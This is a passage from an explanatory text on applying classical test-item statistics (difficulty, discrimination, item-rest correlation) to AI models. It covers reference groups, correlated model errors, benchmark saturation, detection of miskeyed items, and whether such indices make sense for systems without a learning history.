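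MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weakly discriminating items. Its average item-rest correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.46, compared with 0.23 for MMLU. Much of this gap comes from difficulty, because the hardest items discriminate poorly on both benchmarks and MMLU has more of them. If MMLU-Pro had MMLU's mix of difficulty, its average would be 0.33, and the gap would shrink by a little over half. The rest could be because MMLU-Pro's items are better, or because the newer models differ more from one another in ability, which raises these correlations whatever the quality of the items.

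### Why the two sets of p are not comparable

The difficulty index p depends on the group, as it did for the two classes that answered the item on percentages. The newer models are generally much stronger than the older ones, so the table doesn't show that MMLU-Pro is the easier benchmark.

The number of options differs too. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten, so a guesser gets about 0.10 on them. A p of 0.30 is close to chance on MMLU but well above it on MMLU-Pro. To find out which benchmark is harder, someone would have to give both to the same models, and the answer might not hold for other models.

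### Does the choice of models matter?

The OpenEval researchers tested how much their MMLU-Pro results depended on their choice of 72 models. They expanded the group to 122 models, drew 1,000 random samples of 72 in which a model could appear more than once, and recalculated the statistics for each sample. On average, the new values correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for p and 0.97 for the item-rest correlation.

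They also left out each of the 17 developers' models in turn. Without the largest set, the 27 Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the correlations with the full group's values were still 0.995 for p and 0.990 for the item-rest correlation. Leaving out OpenAI's 21 models made slightly more difference, but both correlations stayed above 0.98.

These tests are not very demanding. The enlarged group contains the original 72 models, and removing the Qwen models leaves 95 of the 122, so the values being compared come largely from the same answers. A correlation also doesn't detect changes that affect all items equally. If every item's p rose by 0.1, the old and new values would correlate perfectly. The tests are good evidence that no single company's models determine which items appear hard or easy, but they provide little evidence about next year's models.

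### A sample of what?

The usual standard error of p assumes that the examinees are a random sample from some population. For a school test, the population is roughly the pupils who might take it. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* uses Cambridge questions labelled with the learners' level, which only partly identifies who the learners were.

No comparable population of AI models exists. It isn't clear whether a hobbyist's modified model should count as much as one with millions of users, or whether a model that nobody runs any more should count at all. In practice, the reference group is whichever models someone happened to test. Five developers made 85 of the 122 models in the OpenEval check.

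An evaluator can still report as fact that 54 of 72 models got an item right, but using that figure to predict how often other models will succeed is a guess.

Adding near-copies can change p a lot. If five of ten models pass an item, p is 0.5. Adding ten modified versions of one passing model, all of which also pass, raises p to 0.75 but provides hardly any new information. For this reason, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) excludes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models from its item statistics. Developers make these by further training a model, combining several, or training one on another's output. Excluding them removes many near-copies, but also most of the models people use, since developers fine-tune nearly all chatbots.

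D also depends on the mix of strong and weak models. A few very weak models in the group will give most items a fairly high D, just as one weak model produced most of the spread on the Spanish medical exam. Those items may still be no help in choosing between the strong models.

### Models that share mistakes

Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They did this with 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another.

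| | 349 models, 12,032 questions | 71 models, 14,042 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching wrong answers | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |

A shared developer raised the agreement by 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. A shared architecture added 8 points on the first, the only leaderboard for which architectures were known. These effects are small compared with the overall figures, so models from different companies must share many wrong answers too. More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

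One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An evaluator who tried to avoid near-copies by choosing models from different developers would have included both.

Matching mistakes do not prove that models depend on one another, since students who have never met also choose the same tempting wrong option. If 40 models choose that option independently, they provide good evidence that p is low, but if all 40 picked up the mistake from the same web page, their answers amount to only one observation.

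Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with part of this problem. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose free writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike. They compared the writing using a measure based on file compression.

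Question difficulty probably explains some of that excess. The chance level assumes that two models fail independently, but even unrelated models tend to fail the same hard questions. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs is better evidence of dependence, because all the pairs answered the same questions.

When models fail on the same questions, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but wrong answers outvoted the right one too often for the majority to match the best model.

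Survey statisticians have a standard way to allow for examinees who come in clusters. If each cluster has m members, and the results of two members on an item correlate at ρ, then

effective number of examinees = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 72 models on MMLU-Pro came from 20 model families, an average of 3.6 per family. If ρ were 0.5, they would give about as much information as 31 independent models, and the standard error at a p of 0.5 would be 0.09 instead of 0.06.

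Nobody has measured ρ for these items, but the OpenEval checks allow a rough estimate of its effect. The average standard error of p was 0.052 in random samples of 72 models. It was 0.072 when the researchers treated whole developers as the unit, even though they used all 122 models. By this measure, the 122 models give about as much precision as 38 independent ones. The researchers offer these standard errors as descriptive figures only, and they don't account for mistakes that models from different developers share.

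### How many models are enough?

D is imprecise when there are few models, even if they are fully independent. With 72 models, the top and bottom 27 per cent contain 19 models each. If about half of each group passes an item, the standard error of D is √(0.5/19), or 0.16. With 12 models, each group has three members, and the standard error is 0.41.

A tester who keeps items with a D of at least 0.2 will therefore keep many that deserve to go. The last column below gives the chance that an item with a p of 0.5 passes this test when success on it is unrelated to ability:

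| Models | Models in each group | Standard error of D | Useless items with D of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.41 | 34% |
| 72 | 19 | 0.16 | 13% |
| 252 | 68 | 0.09 | 1% |

With 12 models, D can take only seven values, and a single answer moves it by a third. The item-rest correlation does better because it uses every model. When an item's true correlation is zero, the standard error is about 0.12 with 72 models and 0.30 with 12. Both figures are calculated as if the models were independent, so the true errors are larger.

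Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, show the risk of relying on the answers of very few models. They wanted to replace a long benchmark with a short one that ranks models in the same order. One existing method picks items by comparing their columns in the response matrix. With ten models, there are only 1,024 possible columns of 1s and 0s, while MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so many different items have identical columns. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, 50 items chosen this way gave a ranking that correlated with the full one at 0.84, compared with 0.92 for 50 items chosen at random. Random choice also did better with 50 items on the other two benchmarks in the main comparison, but it did worse on all three with ten items.

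### When items reach the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. In this invented example, the same item goes to 72 current models in each of three years:

| Year | Right in top 19 | Right in bottom 19 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 2025 | 19 | 13 | 0.32 |
| 2026 | 19 | 19 | 0 |

By 2026 the item is at ceiling, at least for these two groups. It had already stopped being useful for comparing the best models by 2025, when all of the top 19 passed. The D of 0.32 came entirely from failures among the weakest models, and D calculated within the top 19 alone would have been zero.

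*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same point with a formal model, in which an item discriminates most among leading AI models when its difficulty is close to their ability. An evaluator could address this by calculating D from leading models only, but there are never many of them, and D becomes less precise with fewer models.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a simpler rule that doesn't require D. It counts an item as saturated if the three strongest models in the reference group all get it right, and it replaces the reference group every six months. If those three models come from closely related families, they could all pass an item that other strong models would fail.

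All or nearly all models answer large parts of current benchmarks correctly. *MMGist* (2026) reports results for 12 models on 23,250 questions, many of them about images. Average accuracy was above 90 per cent on 49.7 per cent of the questions, which for a right-or-wrong question means that at most one model failed. A question that one model fails separates 11 of the 66 possible pairs of models, while one that half of them fail separates 36. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 non-multiple-choice questions about Indian financial rules. All 12 models had the same result on 148 of the questions (36 per cent), so those questions separated no pairs.

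Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation for whole benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with its standard error:

saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than the error. By this measure, 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

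That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root. Take a benchmark of 1,000 items on which the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best 89. With the square root, the standard error is 7.4 points and the index is 0.85, which they class as high. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points and the index is 0.005, which is very low. When they recalculated the index using the full number of items, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, however, so the index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting the saturated ones.

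They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are equally good but still far from the best possible score. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again after an advance in training. Saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered what the benchmark was meant to test, but it is still a reason to stop using the benchmark for ranking.

Benchmarks can reach this point quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that its makers designed to be very hard for AI. In January 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its index of model ability (VentureBeat). In September, the company also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the benchmark was saturated (Artificial Analysis,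 2026).

A saturated item may still provide information that is lost when answers are scored 1 or 0. In the study with the half-yearly reference groups, another AI model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder items. The average squared error was less than a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average older one. The method was less reliable in earlier periods, and it underestimated the first models that reason at length before answering.

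### Why use such simple statistics?

Because the models are so few and overlap so much, there is a good case for using statistics that anyone can check. A reader with the response matrix can recalculate p by counting and D by sorting and counting. The OpenEval researchers chose classical statistics partly because they are calculated directly from the observed scores with minimal assumptions.

More elaborate methods can give unreliable results with reference groups of this size. In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath fitted item response models to the answers of 42 to 91 language models on six benchmarks. The typical discrimination value was about 2, but a few items had values above 100. A version that allowed for guessing gave unstable results.

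Measured difficulty can also correct item writers' beliefs about how hard their items are. Pall's questions were labeled easy, medium or hard based on the number of reasoning steps, but the labels predicted actual difficulty for only three of the 12 models.

The item-rest correlation assumes that the other items measure the ability the test is meant to measure. bAbI, an older benchmark, includes a set of about 1,000 simple deductions such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" The OpenEval researchers sorted these items into three clusters according to which models passed them. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models apparently tended to answer "wolf" whatever the question. An item with that answer could therefore correlate well with hundreds of others and still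 show very little about deduction.

Such a check requires the items and the individual answers, but publishing them makes the items more likely to end up in a new model's training data. The OpenEval researchers suggest keeping some items secret, limiting access to registered researchers, or delaying publication until an evaluation cycle is over. Even when the answers stay private, a developer can say which models the reference group contains and how many companies made them, so readers know for which models p measures difficulty.

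## Can low discrimination find faulty benchmark questions?

The wrong key on the biology test's antibiotics item gave it a negative D, and the same can happen when AI models are the examinees. One MMLU question on computer security asks which of four things is not a classic security property. The answer is correctness, but the key gives availability. If 72 models answered this item, the counts for the top and bottom 19 might look like this:

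| Option | Top 19 | Bottom 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (the true answer) | 18 | 8 |
| Availability (the answer in the key) | 1 | 6 |
| Integrity | 0 | 3 |
| Confidentiality | 0 | 2 |

D would be 0.53 with the right key, but with the wrong one it is (1 − 6)/19, or −0.26. It is negative because nearly all the strong models give the correct answer and are marked wrong, while some of the weak ones guess the answer that the key wrongly lists as correct.

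The warning disappears when every model knows the right answer, because nobody chooses the keyed answer, availability, and p and D are both zero. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 114 models 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, some of which ask for the best of several replies to a user. On 27 items, all 108 models that write text disagreed with the key. Land and Bikel read these items and judged the key wrong on 22 and a matter of taste on the other five.

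### Three warning signs

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions in nine benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medicine, Thai and AI safety. They took results from HELM, a public leaderboard, which gave them response matrices with 40 to 91 models and 252 to 5,693 items. Not all the items were multiple-choice.

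They calculated three statistics for each item. One was the item-total correlation, with the item left in the total. The other two compare items in pairs. Suppose that 80 models answer items A and B:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

The ordinary correlation between the two items is 0.47, and the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.68. The tetrachoric correlation treats each right answer as a sign that a hidden, normally distributed quantity was above a cut-off, and estimates how strongly the two items' hidden quantities would have to correlate to produce these counts. Truong and colleagues averaged each item's tetrachoric correlations with all the others.

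The scalability coefficient adds up an item's covariances with the other items and compares the sum with its typical size if the items were unrelated:

Z = √(n − 1) × ΣCov/√(ΣVar·Var)

Here n is the number of models, Var·Var is the product of the two items' variances, and both sums run over all the other items.

If a model's chance of passing each item depends on a single ability, and more of that ability never lowers the chance, these statistics should be negative only by chance. Truong and colleagues argue that people who summarize a benchmark with one average score already assume a single ability. They also show that two sound items can correlate negatively when a test draws on several abilities.

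For each benchmark, they used the tetrachoric correlations to pick the 50 most suspicious items for review. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native speaker checked the Thai ones, and one of the safety benchmark's creators checked its questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items were faulty.

### What does 84 per cent precision mean?

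Of the 50 reviewed items, 42 were faulty, a precision of 84 per cent. Precision does not show how many of the thousands of unreviewed items are faulty.

An earlier study had listed 88 of the 997 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as faulty, which gives a rough idea of how many faults the statistics can find. Each of the three statistics found many of the 88 quickly and the rest more slowly, and none found them all. A reviewer who reads 50 questions can find at most 57 per cent of the 88, even if all 50 are faulty. The new review also found 16 faulty questions that were not on the earlier list.

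The baseline for precision is the share of faulty items a reviewer would find by picking at random. If 88 of the 997 questions are faulty, 50 random ones should include about 4. But the list left out grading errors, in which the script marks a correct answer wrong. For one question about a total price, the script accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions, they found about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of grading. If the rest of GSM8K is similar, 50 random questions would include about 15 faulty ones.

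Errors like these can change how models rank. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

Land and Bikel flagged 874 items with a statistic from item response theory, and 81 per cent of these, about 710, had a wrong or debatable key. Only 3 per cent of the unflagged items did, but with more than 18,000 of them, that is an estimated 550 missed items. GPT-5.4 judged the keys after reading other models' arguments for and against each one, so its verdicts may share the strong models' mistakes.

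The method also needs many different models. On GSM8K, precision rose as Truong and colleagues added models and developers. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

### Signed isotonic R²

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) proposes another statistic, the signed isotonic R². For each pair of items, the method fits the curve that best predicts the score on one item from the score on the other, using any shape that only rises or only falls. R² is the share of the predicted item's variance that the curve explains, and it gets a minus sign if success on one item tends to go with failure on the other. An item's value is the average over all the pairs that include it, and reviewers check the items with the lowest values first.

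An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can understate a relationship that rises steeply and then levels off. It can also miss a bad item. Hardy and colleagues describe an ambiguous item that works normally among weak examinees but gives erratic results among strong ones. The correlation averages over both groups, so it may look acceptable. They add that comparing an item with the total score on all the other items can hide its conflicts with particular ones.

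For items scored right or wrong, however, the curve has only two points, so a straight line fits it exactly. The signed isotonic R² is then the ordinary correlation squared, with its sign kept, as the paper's appendix confirms. For items A and B above, it is 0.22. Any advantage over the item-rest correlation for these items must come from comparing items in pairs and from squaring the correlation.

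The table gives the chance that a random faulty item ranks as more suspicious than a random sound one. Pure guessing would score 0.5.

| Statistic | MMLU high-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five other MMLU subjects | Science test for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| Average correlation with each other item | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

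The new statistic did much better than the item-rest correlation on high-school mathematics, but most of that gain came from averaging ordinary correlations pair by pair. There was hardly any difference on the other two AI benchmarks. The science test had only 20 items, so a few of them could account for the gap. The best argument for the new statistic is its performance on small response matrices, where it had the best average rank among more than 100 statistics in repeated trials with 50 models and 200 items.

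All the figures for the AI benchmarks are probably too high, because the lists of faulty items came partly from a review by Truong and colleagues, who chose items with low tetrachoric correlations. Faulty items with normal correlations were less likely to be reviewed, and unreviewed items counted as sound.

### Other reasons for low discrimination

A wrong key is only one possible cause. Finding the others usually means reading the item and the models' replies:

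| Cause | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | After a first paid hour at $15, "each hour after that is twice the cost", so three hours cost $75 or $105 | Whether strong models give a defensible answer that the key rejects |
| Grading error | The script rejects "$7.00" | The full replies, not just the scores |
| Leaked item | A weak model memorized the answer during training | Whether it still passes when the item is reworded |
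| Different skill | A safety question uses "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that write about actual birds score better | Whether the benchmark is meant to test this skill |
| Tempting wrong option | Strong models agree on a plausible mistake | An expert's own solution |
| Ceiling or floor | Every model passes, or every model fails | The value of p, and the key if p is zero |

A model's answers to items with wrong keys can help reveal whether a benchmark leaked into its training data. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, a program that scores replies instead of writing them. Land and Bikel found that it agreed with suspect keys 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It may have seen those keys in training or been tuned too closely to this kind of benchmark, and its answers alone don't show which.

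A question with a tempting wrong option is particularly hard to distinguish from one with a wrong key. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while strong models all choose the same plausible answer and get the question wrong. Land and Bikel saw this pattern on six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science benchmark. They assumed the keys were right because experts had written and checked them, but some of the six keys could still be wrong.

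The list of suspicious items also depends on which models take the test. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ordered six models from weakest to strongest and collected 20 answers to each item from every model. They flagged an item if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8 per cent of items when the models came from one family and 28 per cent when they came from a mixture of families. Their test allows false alarms on about 5 per cent of sound items, so the 3.8 per cent figure is not evidence of faulty items.

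On GPQA, they flagged between 48 and 58 per cent of items, depending on the models. It is unlikely that half of the questions are faulty. Models with different strengths in physics, chemistry and biology could produce the same pattern, and Hu and colleagues list specialization as a possible cause, along with faulty items and scoring errors.

### Why not delete suspicious items automatically?

The item-rest correlation identifies faulty items well at the very bottom of the list, but less well further up. In the data from Land and Bikel, 88 per cent of the 200 lowest items had a wrong key, leaving aside debatable ones. Among the lowest 874, only 67 per cent had a wrong or debatable key, so deleting them all without review would have saved reviewers' time but removed nearly 290 sound items.

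Those sound items are likely to be the ones that test something unusual. Suppose a medical benchmark has 90 items on diagnosis and 10 on calculating drug doses, and models that are better at diagnosis are no better at doses. Like the map questions on the geography test, the dose items will have low discrimination. Two models take the test:

| | Diagnosis (90 items) | Doses (10 items) | Total | Score without dose items |
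|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 81 | 3 | 84 | 90% |
| Model Y | 74 | 10 | 84 | 82% |

Deleting the dose items would probably make the benchmark more reliable, but a hospital using it would then choose model X without any warning that the model gets most doses wrong. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that selecting items by their average tetrachoric correlation can favour redundant items and narrow what a test measures, and that a low item-total correlation may reflect a varied test rather than a bad item.

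An item can be faulty for one purpose and useful for another. In a question from a Thai exam, a doctor is rushing to an emergency when the national anthem starts, during which people are expected to stand still. The answer marked correct is to run by a route where nobody can see. Truong and colleagues class the question as ambiguous because taking the quickest route is easier to defend morally. The question is a poor test of reasoning, but someone might keep it to test whether a model can identify the answer Thai examiners expect.

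Automatic deletion would also hide mistakes that strong models share. If they all give the same wrong answer to a sound item, the item will have a negative D and be deleted. A new model that answered it correctly would then get no credit.

When a review finds a fault, it's often better to repair the item than to remove it. Accepting "$7.00" as an answer, for example, keeps a good arithmetic problem in the test. AI can do some of the reviewing. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 examine the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98 per cent of those it called invalid were invalid.

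*Auto Benchmark Audit*, the system described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), has AI agents collect a benchmark's files and record each problem with supporting evidence. An agent that reads the items directly can catch a wrong key even when every model fails the item and D is zero. But it may pick the same wrong option as the models that took the test, so someone who knows the subject should check its verdict before anyone changes or removes an item.

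## Do the indices make sense for a system with no learning trajectory?

A negative D can reveal a wrong key because strong examinees usually know more than weak ones. In a classroom, they usually know more because they have learned more from the same lessons. If, after thirty pupils have had lessons on fractions, 7 of the top 8 can subtract 3/4 from 2 1/3 and only 2 of the bottom 8 can, a teacher will naturally read the D of 0.63 as the gap between pupils who have learned to do this and pupils who haven't yet.

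That reading goes beyond the data. D comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't measure anyone's progress, and a pupil who learned fractions from an older sister last year will be in the top group too. Gordon states the assumption that the upper 27 per cent are competent in what the test measures and the lower 27 per cent are not. This assumption becomes safer as the gap between the two groups' scores grows.

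### Tests that everyone should pass

If the lessons go well, D falls. Suppose that two weeks later all thirty pupils can do the subtraction. The item now has a p of 1 and a D of 0, although its wording has not changed.

This is normal for a mastery test, or criterion-referenced test. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) traces the idea to Robert Glaser, who in 1963 placed a pupil's result on a line from no proficiency to perfect performance. A pupil's place on that line doesn't depend on how the rest of the class did. James Popham and T. R. Husek concluded in 1969 that differences between pupils are irrelevant to such a test.

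Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, thought this went too far. An item may have no variance in one sample, but it must have some in the population for which the test was designed. The fraction item meets this requirement if the population includes pupils who have not had the lessons yet. If those pupils would also get an item right, it cannot show whether anyone has mastered fractions.

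### Comparing a class with itself

In 1966, Richard Cox and Julie Vargas proposed an index that brings the untaught pupils in. The class takes the test before the lessons and again afterwards, and the tester subtracts one proportion correct from the other:

before-and-after index = p after teaching − p before teaching

Here are three invented items for the class of thirty, with D calculated from the second sitting:

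| Item | Right before | Right after | Before-and-after index | D after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3/4 from 2 1/3 | 6 | 30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Which is larger, 1/2 or 1/4? | 29 | 30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| A long word problem about a train timetable | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

A tester who selects by D would keep only the timetable problem, on which the lessons made hardly any difference. That problem probably separates good readers from poor ones. The first two items also have the same D, though the pupils had to learn one and already knew the other.

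Cox and Vargas ranked real items by both kinds of index and found a fairly low correlation between the two rankings. Dziuban and Vickery note that selection by the traditional index would have rejected some items that suit a mastery test. They also describe a trial in which Stephen Ivens wrote six multiple-choice items for each of ten objectives in a basic statistics course and gave all sixty before and after the course. He then built one test from the items with the largest gains and another from those with the smallest, and concluded that the gains were an efficient basis for choosing items.

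According to van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, the pre-post difference index needs two sittings and is built from p values that depend on the pupils. If 18 of 30 pupils can already answer an item correctly before the lessons, the index for that item can't exceed 0.40, however good the lessons are. *Assessing Instructional Sensitivity Using the Pre-Post Difference Index* (2018) still recommends it to educators as a simple but robust tool. Many test makers don't check whether their items respond to teaching, and Naumann (2014) observes that this question usually stays open.

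### The objection

The learning-trajectory objection to using these statistics on machines has three steps:

1. D is informative about learning only if the examinees are at different points on a comparable path from not knowing a subject to knowing it.
2. A deployed AI model is not on such a path. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same from one question to the next, and it has no classmates who took the same course.
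3. High-scoring and low-scoring models therefore do not mark later and earlier stages of learning, and D tells us nothing about learning when the examinees are models.

The conclusion is only about learning. To conclude that D is meaningless for machines, one would also have to assume that D has no use except as a sign of learning.

### Tests made for another population

A related argument starts from the people a test was tried out on. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

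They describe two mismatches between human tests and models. First, testers choose and score items using the answers of a defined group of people, and a model doesn't belong to that group. Second, psychologists derived concepts such as personality from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives, and different concepts may best describe how models differ.

Their condition for carrying a test over to a new group is measurement invariance. For an item scored right or wrong, it requires that

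P(right | ability a, machine) = P(right | ability a, person)

for every level of ability a. Differential item functioning, which some of the chemistry items seemed to show between chatbots and students, is a failure of this condition. The condition says nothing about how either examinee came by the ability. A machine could learn exactly as a pupil does and fail it, or have no learning history at all and pass.

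The argument is strongest against using people's p and D to interpret a machine's score. It is weaker when an evaluator calculates both indices from models' answers, because the indices then don't come from people. But Sühr and colleagues also doubt that one test works equally well for all models. The benchmark MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise a model's total by training it on more law. They think it would be absurd to say this raised the model's general intelligence.

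This gives some support to the third step of the objection. If the top models in a reference group rank highest because of extra legal training, D will be higher for law items, and the gap between the top and bottom groups will reflect what developers chose to train on rather than how far each model has come along a shared learning path.

### D needs differences, not lessons

The discrimination index, D = (U − L)/m, can be used even when differences in score don't come from learning. The formula requires examinees with different total scores, but those scores can differ for any reason. D worked well in Lentz's trial with a test of conservatism, although high scorers on such a test have not learned more than low scorers.

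The objection also overstates how well D tracks learning in people. If high and low scorers in a class were good stand-ins for taught and untaught pupils, D and the before-and-after index should pick out much the same items. Gordon compared the two indices on the items used in the expert–novice study. On the multiple-choice items, the indices were not significantly related, and the best half by one index did not overlap significantly with the best half by the other. On the true-false items, they were significantly related, but neither index accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variance in the other.

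Some of this disagreement must come from chance errors in both indices, because the samples were only class-sized. Still, a teacher who wants to know which items students answer better after being taught should test the class before and after teaching, rather than infer it from D.

The second step is partly right, since a deployed model's weights stay the same during a test. But a pupil doesn't learn much during an exam either. The indices depend on having examinees at earlier stages for comparison. Such pupils are already there in the lower half of the class or in the year below, but someone has to find or make the equivalent for a model.

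### Machines at different stages

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that, over ten administrations of a 100-item test, five models answered 88 of the items correctly every time. D is zero for all 88, just as it was for two of the fraction items after the lessons. The final scores can't show which of the 88 were always easy and which required something the models had to learn in training. To find out, a researcher would have to give the items to models that know less.

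Training supplies such examinees. It adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. In this invented example, eight checkpoints from one training run answer three items:

| Item | Checkpoints 1 to 4 | Checkpoints 5 to 8 | Late minus early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a common word | 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0.25 |
| Subtracting mixed fractions | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1.00 |
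| A puzzle with a tempting wrong option | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | −0.50 |

If total scores rise steadily through the run, the last column is both a before-and-after index and a D whose groups are the upper and lower halves of the checkpoints. The model learned the first item early in training and the second midway through. Either it sometimes guessed the third correctly before settling on a wrong option, or the key for that item is wrong.

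The method is in some ways cleaner than testing a class twice. Taking a test doesn't change a checkpoint, so a researcher can give it new items years later. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can also equalize models' knowledge by controlling their training data or by training them further on the tested task. Because a model can be copied and a child can't, a researcher could also test a model, train one copy on a chapter about fractions and another on a chapter about percentages, and test both again.

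However, a high D across checkpoints doesn't show that the items measure the same ability. In a school with pupils of all ages, taller children spell better because height and spelling ability both increase with age. Chemistry and grammar scores may likewise rise together simply because the model has trained for longer. Eight checkpoints from one run are also more like one examinee tested eight times than eight examinees, so a D calculated from them describes that run and may not hold for another model.

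Models of different sizes offer another series of weaker and stronger examinees, but their sizes are not stages of learning. A small model that has finished training will not become a larger one.

Researchers can also make weak examinees on purpose. *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees* (Maeda, 2024) describes how Lalor and colleagues did this in 2019. They damaged random shares of a training set to produce 1,000 versions of different quality, then trained a model on each to judge the sentiment of a text, such as positive or negative. The models differed in accuracy, and Lalor and colleagues used their answers to estimate each item's difficulty. Others later estimated discrimination in the same way.

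These models form a genuine reference group, and the cause of the differences between them is known. But they are more like 1,000 pupils who have finished a course using textbooks with different numbers of misprints than 1,000 pupils at different points in the course.

### Do weaker models resemble weaker students?

Maeda tried to build machine examinees that answer like students at different levels of ability. Maeda used 466 multiple-choice questions on English grammar, each answered by an average of about 3,200 American students. For 396 of these questions, Maeda calculated how often students at each of 61 ability levels, from three standard deviations below the mean to three above, would choose each option. Maeda then trained a separate version of a small language model to reproduce the choices at each level.

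On the 70 questions held back from training, the AI examinees' results moderately resembled the students'. With the best method, the correlation between the two was 0.49 for p and 0.44 for the item-total correlation. Simulated students, whose answers came directly from the known properties of the items, reached 0.99 and 0.93. The method failed badly on 11 questions because the most and least able AI examinees had about the same chance of answering correctly, even where real students of high and low ability differed.

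The 61 levels also did not come from anything like learning grammar. To save time, Maeda trained the most able examinee first, then lowered its ability a tenth of a standard deviation at a time until it reached the lowest level. The order of the examinees came from the students' data, and the models went through it in reverse.

Ordinary models provide a further test, since some are better than others. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, published in June 2026, compared 42 models with learners of English on 793 Cambridge reading questions. Among the wrong options of 502 questions, those that attracted many models also tended to attract many learners, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was only 0.09 for whether a wrong option attracts mainly weak or strong examinees, so weak models do not seem to choose the same wrong options as weak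 readers.

### Asking a model to act as a student

Having one model play both weak and strong students, a cheaper approach, made little difference to average accuracy in the Cambridge study. The researchers told each of the 42 models to answer as a lower-, medium- or higher-proficiency test-taker, and also ran it with no such instruction. Accuracy rose with each step up in assigned proficiency for only 8 models. About 7 would be expected by chance, since three different numbers in random order are ascending one time in six. On average, accuracy was 0.56 percentage points higher in the higher-proficiency role than in the lower-proficiency role, a difference of between four and five questions out of 793.

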